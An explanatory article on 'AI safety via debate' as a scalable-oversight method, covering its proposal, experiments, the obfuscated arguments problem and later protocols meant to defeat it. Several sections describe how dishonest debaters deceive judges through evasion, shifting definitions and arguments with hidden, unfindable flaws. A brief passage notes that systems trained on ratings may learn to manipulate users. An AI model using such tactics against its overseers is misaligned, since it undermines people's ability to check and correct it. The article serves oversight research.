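# Can debate supervise superhuman AI? AI safety via debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

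## The 2018 proposal to have two AIs argue before a human judge

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their trainers can neither work out nor check themselves. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who decides which one earns a reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in May 2018. They hoped that honest answers would win even when the judge knew far less than the debaters. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided.

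### Where human ratings stop working

Developers commonly teach a language model what people want by having raters score or compare its outputs, then training it to produce the kind that scores well. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that introduced the proposal, gives two examples of jobs that people may not be able to judge: acting in a computer-security environment and coordinating a large number of industrial robots.

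*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described how trainers then tend to fall back on something they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that optimises hard for that measure may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike said that AI systems take on harder tasks each year, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them. Leike expected training on human feedback to start failing when the systems' tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

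Irving's approach starts from the fact that judging is often easier than doing. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he gave the example of a gymnast's flip, which a spectator can appreciate without being able to perform it. Some answers look good but hide a flaw that a human judge would recognise if someone pointed it out. On harder questions, the judge cannot tell whether the objection is sound until someone replies to it. Each added reply allows the judge to assess more questions.

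### How the game works

The 2018 proposal turns this back-and-forth into a game with fixed rules.

1. The trainers put a question, or a proposed action, to two debaters.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser forfeits, which makes the game zero-sum.

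The debaters are allowed to give the same answer, and the proposers hoped that training would lead both to tell the truth. The two debaters can be copies of one model that improves by debating itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved by playing Go against itself. Because human time is expensive, a second model would learn to predict the human judge's verdict and replace the judge during most of the training.

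OpenAI illustrated the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge began by comparing two holidays and now faces a question about passport processing times, which anyone can look up.

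The same rules can apply to much larger pieces of work. Irving imagined two debaters who each write a 300-page book and then argue over which is better. If one book has a malicious argument buried in the middle, the other debater only has to point to it. If judges reliably punish such passages, the best opening move is to write a good book.

Debate is primarily a way to train a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls it a "reward-labeling protocol", a procedure for deciding which outputs to reinforce. Irving explained that after training, a user can simply take the model's opening answer. A more careful user can have the model debate itself a thousand times on the question, or judge a few of those debates to learn the reasons for the answer.

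Debate in this sense is easy to confuse with "multiagent debate", a technique for getting better answers from models that are already trained. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the technique. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, with no judge and no training. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gain in accuracy to simple majority voting among the copies.

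### Why honesty might win

The case for debate rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." To illustrate the reasoning, Irving described a trial in which two people who knew quantum computing debated before a judge who did not. The question was whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in a large class called NP. If the dishonest debater, who defends the wrong answer, misstated the definition of NP, the honest debater would end the debate by pointing to the encyclopaedia entry. So the dishonest debater has to stay vague. The honest debater then asks for an algorithm that solves these problems efficiently. None is known, so the dishonest debater must either admit that or invent one, and an invented algorithm will contain a mistake that the honest debater can trace to a line of algebra.

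In the 2018 game, a debater may ignore nine of the opponent's points and win by refuting the tenth, whereas a speaker in competitive debating loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. The proposal depends on this rule because it lets a short exchange stand in for a very large body of argument. "AI safety via debate" warns that judges might find the rule unnatural, because a person who has heard one moving point and one misleading point may go on believing the moving one.

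"AI safety via debate" uses an analogy from complexity theory to explain how large a body of argument a short exchange can cover. Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The paper models the judge as a computer that can handle only problems whose running time grows modestly (polynomially) with their size. Such a judge can still check solutions that it could never have found. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once may take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The class NP consists of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and these are the problems a judge can supervise by reading one answer together with its proof.

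The same judge can supervise PSPACE by watching a debate. PSPACE is the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs, and complexity theorists believe it is far larger than NP. The game of Go illustrates how debate helps. An amateur cannot tell who is ahead in the middle of a professional game, but can check that each move is legal and count the score at the end. Two perfect players would play only one of the astronomically many possible games, but its result would show who held the winning position, because either player would have chosen different moves if those led to a better result.

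Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, wrote the condition out formally. An answer y to a question x is correct exactly when

∃p₁ ∀r₁ ∃p₂ ∀r₂ … ∃pₙ ∀rₙ : v(x, p₁, r₁, …, pₙ, rₙ) = y

where v is the judge's verdict, the p's are the arguments of the debater who proposed y, and the r's are the opponent's replies. In words, there is an opening argument such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a second argument such that, whatever the opponent replies to that, and so on, the judge ends up agreeing that the answer is y.

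Suppose a judge has to check the total of 1,024 numbers but doesn't have time to add them all. Alice claims a total, and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. Each subtotal is a subclaim, one of the smaller claims into which a debater breaks a larger one. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is also false, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After ten rounds they are disputing a single number, which the judge looks up. The judge has used ten additions and one look-up to settle a question that would take 1,023 additions to answer directly. If Alice's total is right, the final number will be right too, whichever halves Bob picks.

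### What the analogy assumes

The PSPACE result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, before a judge who is limited but never makes a mistake. Irving acknowledged how much depends on the first condition. Suppose a debater claims there are no black swans, and exactly one exists. The claim should lose, because the opponent can point to the swan. But an opponent too weak to find it will let the false claim stand, and the judge will take the silence for agreement. Similarly, Bob has to know which half is false in the arithmetic example. The best-known objection to debate, the obfuscated arguments problem, starts from this requirement.

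Lechner and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that proving a winning strategy exists does not show that training will find it. They complain that most theoretical work on debate has analysed the game and ignored the learning. They also doubt the motivation, arguing that an AI system that seems to solve extremely hard problems has probably learned regularities in real-world cases, and that its advantage over people will lie more in what it has learned than in raw computation. If they are right, the theorem still holds, but PSPACE is a poor guide to what debate would be used for.

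Their own model treats debate as a long series of questions in which the debaters must learn what the judge will accept from verdicts alone. They constructed cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Judge errors also do more damage than in ordinary learning from labels, where the learner's error rate can settle near the rate of bad labels. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that the best deterministic learner masters after d mistakes if the judge is perfect. On these problems, if the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d times k. These examples were built to be worst cases, so they don't show how often real training would run into similar problems.

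### A first test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not sustain an argument, so *AI safety via debate* tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a handful of randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit, and the other for a false digit that it had to declare in advance. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and could choose misleading ones but not lie about what a pixel showed.

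The judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from six random pixels. When the six pixels came from a debate, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figure rose from 48.2% for random pixels to 85.2% for debate. The test was strict in that the dishonest debater tried all nine false digits on each image and scored a win if any of them succeeded. But much of the gain depended on requiring the dishonest debater to declare its lie in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest side won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

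The experiment showed that evidence selected by two opposing debaters can help a judge more than random evidence, at least for this judge. It provided little evidence about human judges, because the judge was a network with no prejudices about the answer and the arguments were pixels that could not be false. The debaters' only advantage was that they saw more than the judge, whereas the AI systems that motivate the proposal would also reason better. The debaters were also not trained. A search program chose their moves by simulating thousands of continuations with full access to the judge, so the results show what happens when debaters play well, but not whether training would produce such debaters.

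The team tested debate with people only in informal games. In one, two human debaters described a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and each could reveal a single pixel. OpenAI reported that the honest player tended to win. In the quantum computing debate, the judge misunderstood the question early on and nobody noticed, which made it harder for Irving, the honest debater, to argue his case.

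### Weaknesses that the proposers named

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that human judgement was the most important reason for concern about debate. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, so if one debater opens with a popular falsehood, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. The proposers suggested using panels of judges, training judges, and keeping to questions that people judge well. They also wondered whether a judge could follow a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long in unfamiliar mathematics, even if each step were simple. They expected readers to be uneasy about this and treated it as a question to test by experiment.

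Self-play had worked in Go and other games, but no theory guaranteed that it would settle on the best play in debate. The proposers described a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget, through lack of practice, how to expose lies, so that one of them can lie again and win for a while. Training models to be convincing also sounds uncomfortably like training them to deceive. Rewarding both debaters for honesty instead seemed worse to the proposers, because without an independent test of honesty, the two could agree on a consistent set of falsehoods and both be rewarded.

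Some good answers can't be supported by a short argument. A forecaster who has studied years of weather data may rightly feel that it will rain tomorrow without being able to give a chain of reasons. Irving feared that if debate could not use such intuition, less safe methods would outperform it. Debating also takes more computation than answering directly. The proposers did not intend debate to keep a model reliable under unusual or hostile inputs, and they expected developers to need other techniques for that.

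### Other ways to stretch a human judge

Debate grew out of iterated amplification, an earlier idea of Christiano's that he, Shlegeris and Amodei set out in a 2018 paper. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer in one step, and the cycle starts again with a slightly better model. The model learns by imitation, so there is no winner or loser. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five artificial computing tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person, and the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. They noted that this did not show whether people can break down real problems.

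Irving worried that in amplification, the person may miss the question that matters. Suppose a team assesses a job application and never asks whether the applicant's name is swaying them. Every sub-answer can then carry the same bias. In a debate, an opponent trying to win has a reason to point out the bias, but this depends on debaters strong enough to find it.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which a human rates a model's work with help from AI assistants. To train a model that writes novels, the user first trains simpler models to summarise plots or check grammar, then rates the novels with their help. The user decides how to divide up the evaluation, perhaps with advice from other models. The novel-writing model's reward comes from these assisted ratings, and each assistant's reward comes from ratings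 of its own, simpler work. It was an open question whether small errors in the assistants would grow into large errors in the models they help to evaluate. On debate, Leike and colleagues asked whether truth keeps its advantage when facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two debaters with a forecaster and a trader. The forecaster predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the process. The trader looks for the argument that will move the human furthest from that prediction, and the size of the shift determines its reward. The two repeat this until the forecasts stop changing, without anyone having to break the question into parts. The developers then keep the forecaster and discard the trader.

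Hubinger preferred this arrangement mainly because each model needs to optimize only for its current step. A debater has to plan across a whole debate, and it would be hard to check whether its plans extend to later debates and to deployment. It seemed easier to check that a model does no multi-step planning at all. The forecaster could also serve as a separate overseer of the trader. The human's final view would reflect every argument likely to be convincing, whereas a debate covers only the two positions the debaters chose. Hubinger acknowledged that market making, like debate, is vulnerable to false arguments that people find more convincing than true ones.

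A commenter on the post replied that the scheme gives up debate's main theoretical advantage. A debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, while a human in the market must reach the right conclusion from the arguments shown. To add a long list of numbers, the market needs a transcript as long as the list, while debate needs one that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Hubinger answered that the trader could cite the forecaster's figures for the two halves of the list. The commenter pointed out that the human would then be relying on figures nobody had checked, and that two wrong figures could each be used to justify the other. Hubinger thought a human could in principle prevent this by accepting only arguments that rest on smaller claims. The commenter doubted that, outside simple arithmetic, people could tell which claims were smaller.

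## The objection that some false arguments cannot be refuted

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell suggested testing debate by having two people who know a subject stand in for the AI debaters while a layperson judges them. These experiments need no machine learning, so social scientists could run them without waiting for better models.

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Testing this requires practised debaters, since honesty may otherwise win only because nobody has learned to lie well. The question being debated needs a known answer and a plausible wrong one, and the full argument for the right answer must be too long to fit in the debate. The judge should be able to check a few facts, but not to catch liars by signs that an AI would not give. In the game with the hidden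 photograph, for example, a judge could ask each player to name details of the picture for 15 seconds, and a human liar would probably stumble.

They also suspected that judges must pass a threshold for debate to help them. Debate would improve the judgment of someone who drops a bias when it is pointed out, but worsen the judgment of someone who likes hearing the bias confirmed. They didn't know which side of the threshold people are on. In one early trial, two experts debated whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, or roughly, whether random choices let a computer solve more problems quickly. The lay judge sided with the dishonest debater because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

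### Physics puzzles and lay judges

OpenAI then ran a longer series of human debates. *Writeup*, by Beth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work of late 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. It set the target this high because it wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, which a modest gain over an unaided judge would not show.

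Workers hired online made poor judges, partly because they rushed. The team eventually accepted only people who answered all five questions in a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. That selected judges who were careful but not good at physics. But even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a free-form debate could not reliably find the right answer.

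Much of the trouble came from dishonest debaters evading questions. They ignored them, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team therefore switched to recursive debate. In each round, both debaters support their answers with a few subclaims and object to each other's. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the judge can decide. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

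The dishonest debaters then began using terms whose meaning they could change mid-argument. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but that doesn't make the water spill. Water would spill if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it doesn't. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part under attack, and an opponent limited to 250 characters had trouble explaining the switch.

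The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent may question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The opponent learns which part to attack if the copy answers consistently, and can show the judge the contradiction if its answers vary. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as putting the question to a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate.

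A debater could also make several true subclaims that together suggested something false. An opponent who had to attack a single subclaim could not expose this, because each one was true. The team added another question to each round, about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. The opponent can pick that question and dispute what the subclaims suggest together.

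Finally, someone has to choose which subclaim to pursue, and a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same point so that the debate never ended. Under the new rules, debaters lost a small part of their score each time they made this choice. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes explained that an honest debater who has spotted a mistake can accept the penalty several times, because exposing the mistake will win the points back. A dishonest debater attacking a correct argument loses points and finds no mistake that would win them back. The rule relies on the debaters knowing where the mistake is, so it fails when neither of them knows.

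### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes ran into such a case while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but could not say where. Under the rules, an argument stands if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it.

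In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they had been studying. They called them obfuscated arguments. Each supports a false conclusion and contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, though both know it exists. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail where the best play is too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater could often create such a situation on purpose, in ordinary language.

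Barnes and Christiano showed how with an example from formal logic. To argue for a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F (if A is true, then F is true)

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which.

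If the honest debater attacks claim 1, the dishonest debater picks another statement B with even odds and splits the claim again:

1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on B. The same method works for A ⇒ F, with another statement C. One of the four resulting claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being that one.

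Each further level doubles the number of claims without adding a flaw. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. The judge would have to check 512 for an even chance of finding it. When Alice and Bob disputed the sum of 1,024 numbers, ten rounds were enough because Bob could tell in each round which half was wrong. Here the honest debater can't tell which half is wrong, and so has to guess correctly ten times in a row.

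The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false claims that the opponent has not challenged, and with enough of those, almost any answer is easy to defend.

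Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge, is the product of two large primes. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows factors exist without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one to attack could use that ability to factor the number.

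The number is still unfactored. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that a researcher named Lu had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number and the largest of its kind factored by then. By the estimates in *New RSA number factored*, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 2³³, or 8.6 billion, times as much work.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would then count in favour of the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would count for little. Judges could also learn to recognise and reject arguments of this kind. The physics arguments worried them more, because they saw no obvious feature by which judges could recognise those.

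### Why judges can't simply distrust long arguments

A rule against arguments with many steps would hurt honest debaters too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics questions. One argument already had about 30 subclaims when they had expanded less than half of it. An error in any of a large number of subclaims could make the whole argument fail. A judge who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,024 independent steps should be only 36% sure that all of them are right.

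The dishonest debater can exploit this by saying that the honest argument has a flaw somewhere, without being able to say where. The honest debater says the same about the dishonest argument. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost any step in the dishonest one. Even at the bottom of the honest argument, the two sides' estimates for a step differed by at most a few percentage points, such as nearly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a point of physics.

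Asking whether the argument matches how the debater reached the conclusion doesn't help, because an honest expert may have used a shortcut that a layperson can't follow, and then has to construct a different and longer argument for the judge.

A commenter on the post suggested debating whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the expert's suspicion may be hard to justify. After working on many physics problems, an expert may feel that one approach usually gets messy and another stays clean, but be unable to explain why. The judge, who decides the debate, then sees nothing wrong with an argument that the expert finds suspicious.

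### From PSPACE to MA

The 2018 proof that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, as did a later proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have unlimited power. They had hoped that models would understand problems well enough to find the flaw in an argument far too long for anyone to write out. After the physics debates, they concluded that this was too optimistic.

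They concluded that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, judges can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. The class is named for Merlin, who writes out a complete proof, and Arthur, who checks it in polynomial time using random choices. MA is NP with randomness allowed in the checking, so debate loses most of its advantage over reading an answer together with its proof.

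Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. The reply was that this works, and is close to how people would probably run debate in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Debate may be unnecessary for such arguments. Barnes and Christiano noted that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can submit their complete arguments to a model trained to imitate a human checker.

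Arguments of this length can still be far too long for an unaided person to check. Debate also works when a few errors can't overturn the conclusion. If a false conclusion required errors in a tenth of 1,024 steps, a judge who checked 50 of them at random would find an error more than 99% of the time. Later protocols use this exception. Barnes and Christiano believed, however, that many important decisions cannot be settled by arguments this short or this robust.

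### Knowledge that does not come in steps

Debate depends on splitting reasoning into parts that people can check separately, known as factored cognition. Ought, a research organisation, tested this on short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step, without the review or the other steps. Participants identified some of the invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step. This is evidence that people can catch errors with little context, but these arguments were short enough for people to check every step, which they cannot do with obfuscated arguments.

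A comment on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* separated two versions of the factored cognition idea. Iterated amplification needs the strong version, in which a person can work out how to split any question into easier ones. Debate needs only the weak version, in which a suitable split exists and a person can check it once someone supplies it, but the debaters must also be able to find that split. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate because the debaters may be unable to find it. They are also a problem for amplification, because a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer and get a wrong result that looks the same as a right one.

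Some knowledge may not come from step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano distinguished conclusions reached by explicit reasoning from those learned by generalising from data. An expert can be justified in being 90% confident of a conclusion without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. Barnes told Filan that a model might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to claim that it worked on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to dispute one of those claims, but neither debater would remember the data well enough to do this.

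Christiano's idea for this kind of knowledge was imitative generalisation, also called "learning the prior". Barnes illustrated it with a model that labels dog breeds and has seen huskies only in snow. Ordinary training might teach it that snow means husky. Instead, the trainers would search for written instructions that people find plausible in advance and that help them label the known pictures correctly. People would reject a rule about snow, and would then use the better instructions to label new pictures for the model to learn from. Barnes said nobody had a practical version. For large problems the instructions would be too long to read, and it was unclear how to write them in a form that people could understand and a computer could easily improve.

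### Replies to the objection

Richard Ngo gave the most direct reply in *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). He pointed out that the physics puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve a puzzle one way often can't evaluate another approach to it. Ngo thought that top physicists might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, because the debaters may not have known their subject well enough. It doesn't apply to the logical construction, in which the dishonest debater picks statements that neither side can settle, however expert they are.

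Ngo also wanted debaters to be able to make empirical predictions. He argued that verbal argument produced little knowledge outside mathematics for thousands of years, and that progress sped up once people also began testing predictions. A test can settle a dispute even if nobody finds the faulty step. Testing is less useful when a plan's consequences would appear only after people had acted on it.

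Ngo's last objection was to Barnes and Christiano's goal of finding a method that would reveal everything a model knows, so that it could not recommend a plan while hiding the plan's harmful consequences. He considered this unrealistic, since even cooperative people can't put all their knowledge into words. He thought debate would be useful if it gave reliable access to part of what a model knows, and that detecting catastrophes should be much easier than finding the truth about every subtle question. Partial access would be enough only if it included the dangerous facts, and neither side had shown whether it would.

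In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected that a much stronger search for highly rated sentences would break people's ability to recognise good arguments, which developed against human persuaders. Ngo largely agreed, but hoped that debate would let people evaluate more complex arguments and would fail only after it had helped researchers find a better method. Yudkowsky's objection concerns the judge's errors, whereas an obfuscated argument can defeat a judge who never makes one.

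Demski tried to defend debate without relying on factored cognition. He assumed that for every bad proposal or objection, there is an explanation of why it is bad. In his version of the game, the judge assesses each contribution on its merits. A player gains one point for an apparently decisive refutation, the refuted player loses two, and a player who concedes loses no further points. This scoring is meant to make an honest concession more attractive than another lie. Demski claimed only that this version could reach problems in NP, because the extra rounds protect the judge from deception instead of extending the argument.

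Under Demski's assumption, a refutation always exists, but the honest debater still has to find it, and an obfuscated argument is designed to prevent that. After discussion in the comments, Demski accepted that if a dishonest player can always produce another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest from dishonest play. He also conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring.

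Nobody in this exchange had measured how common obfuscated arguments are. When a commenter asked whether other experts had looked for flaws in the published examples, the reply was "not systematically", with the caution that models might be better than people at constructing such arguments. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of them, looked them over and judged that a debater could get good at constructing them with practice. Barnes might notice that an argument in mechanics looked odd, because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but would have had no idea in quantum physics. Barnes remained pessimistic, but did not think the team had established the problem firmly enough that other people should necessarily believe it.

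## Whether new rules can defeat obfuscated arguments

Since 2023, theorists have proposed three sets of rules for debaters with limited computing power. The first makes Alice write out her whole argument. The second makes her show where Bob is wrong, and the third lets Bob check her claims at random. Each set rules out some arguments, including some honest ones.

### Writing out the whole argument

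In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) asked what two debaters of limited power could prove to a much weaker judge. They treated human judgement as a black box, meaning that anyone can ask a person a question and get an answer, but nobody can inspect how the person reached it.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The human answers the same number of questions however long the argument is. An obfuscated argument fails here because a person could check every step and Bob can predict what that person would decide, so he can go through all the steps and find the bad one.

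The same paper extends the result to judgements that people disagree about. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because she estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters answer that one question, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw. Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long review, so the number of ratings needed grows with the square of K. K measures how far the conclusion can move when the ratings move slightly. For a fragile argument, K can be as large as T, in which case the method saves no human ratings.

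The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the full argument must exist in a form people could check. A model that writes software would have to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A model that relies on a shortcut learned from its training data might need an argument as long as the data. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters had to spell out only one path through the argument, an advantage that doubly-efficient debate loses.

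One idea for bringing recursion back was to let Bob test whether Alice can settle the kind of subclaim she is asserting, by giving a fresh copy of her a similar problem whose answer he already knows. This might work for factoring, since Bob can make a test problem by multiplying two primes. For some other problems, nobody knows an efficient way to produce a test question together with its answer.

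### Making Alice find the error

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps recursion but changes who has to locate the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give these rules:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
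3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. If these imply a different probability from the one he gave before, Alice gains the difference when she named the right direction and loses it when she didn't.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

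Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob had to name the false one and would usually guess wrong. Under the new rules, he gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by only 1/100. If she always says that his probability is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average gain of zero. If she hides a flaw in the same way among 100 parts of the chosen subclaim, Bob's error shrinks to 1/10,000. With q subclaims in each round, his error is about 1/q in the first round and 1/q² in the second.

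Bob can therefore beat a dishonest Alice without finding the flaw. Soundness, meaning that an opponent can beat a debater defending a wrong answer, holds for every kind of argument. Completeness, meaning that a debater defending a correct answer can win, requires that Alice can answer all her subclaims correctly and that her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if a small chance of error in each subclaim creates only a small chance of error in the conclusion. It is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more robust argument.

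To see why completeness needs this, suppose that Alice is honest and her conclusion depends on all 100 subclaims being true. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that it could be any of them. This implies that the conclusion is certainly false, but it gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, so Alice can show little error in any one of them. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both.

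An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. In a debate of depth d, an honest Alice with a stable argument has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. For any Alice, some Bob can limit her average payoff to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin he can make arbitrarily small by using more computation.

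These numbers give training only a weak signal in favor of honesty. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, complete honesty guarantees a payoff of 1/256, and answering a fifth of the questions wrongly lowers Alice's maximum payoff by less than a thousandth. The computation Bob needs also grows by a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts.

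The proof shows that such a Bob of moderate size exists, but not how to train him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and it is for an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

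### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules that cover the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person checks the last subclaim.

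Suppose the question is whether most of the 99 papers on a subject support some assumption, and Alice says 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she has miscounted at least 17 of her 66. A paper picked at random from the 66 then has about a one in four chance of exposing her, so ρ is about 4. If she says only 50 of the 99 support it, a single miscounted paper could overturn the result. Then ρ is 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers do support the assumption.

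The savings grow with depth. If each claim splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. When ρ is 4 at every level, Bob's random path has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of ending at a false claim. One debate is a weak test, but about 290 debates on the same question would catch a false answer 99% of the time.

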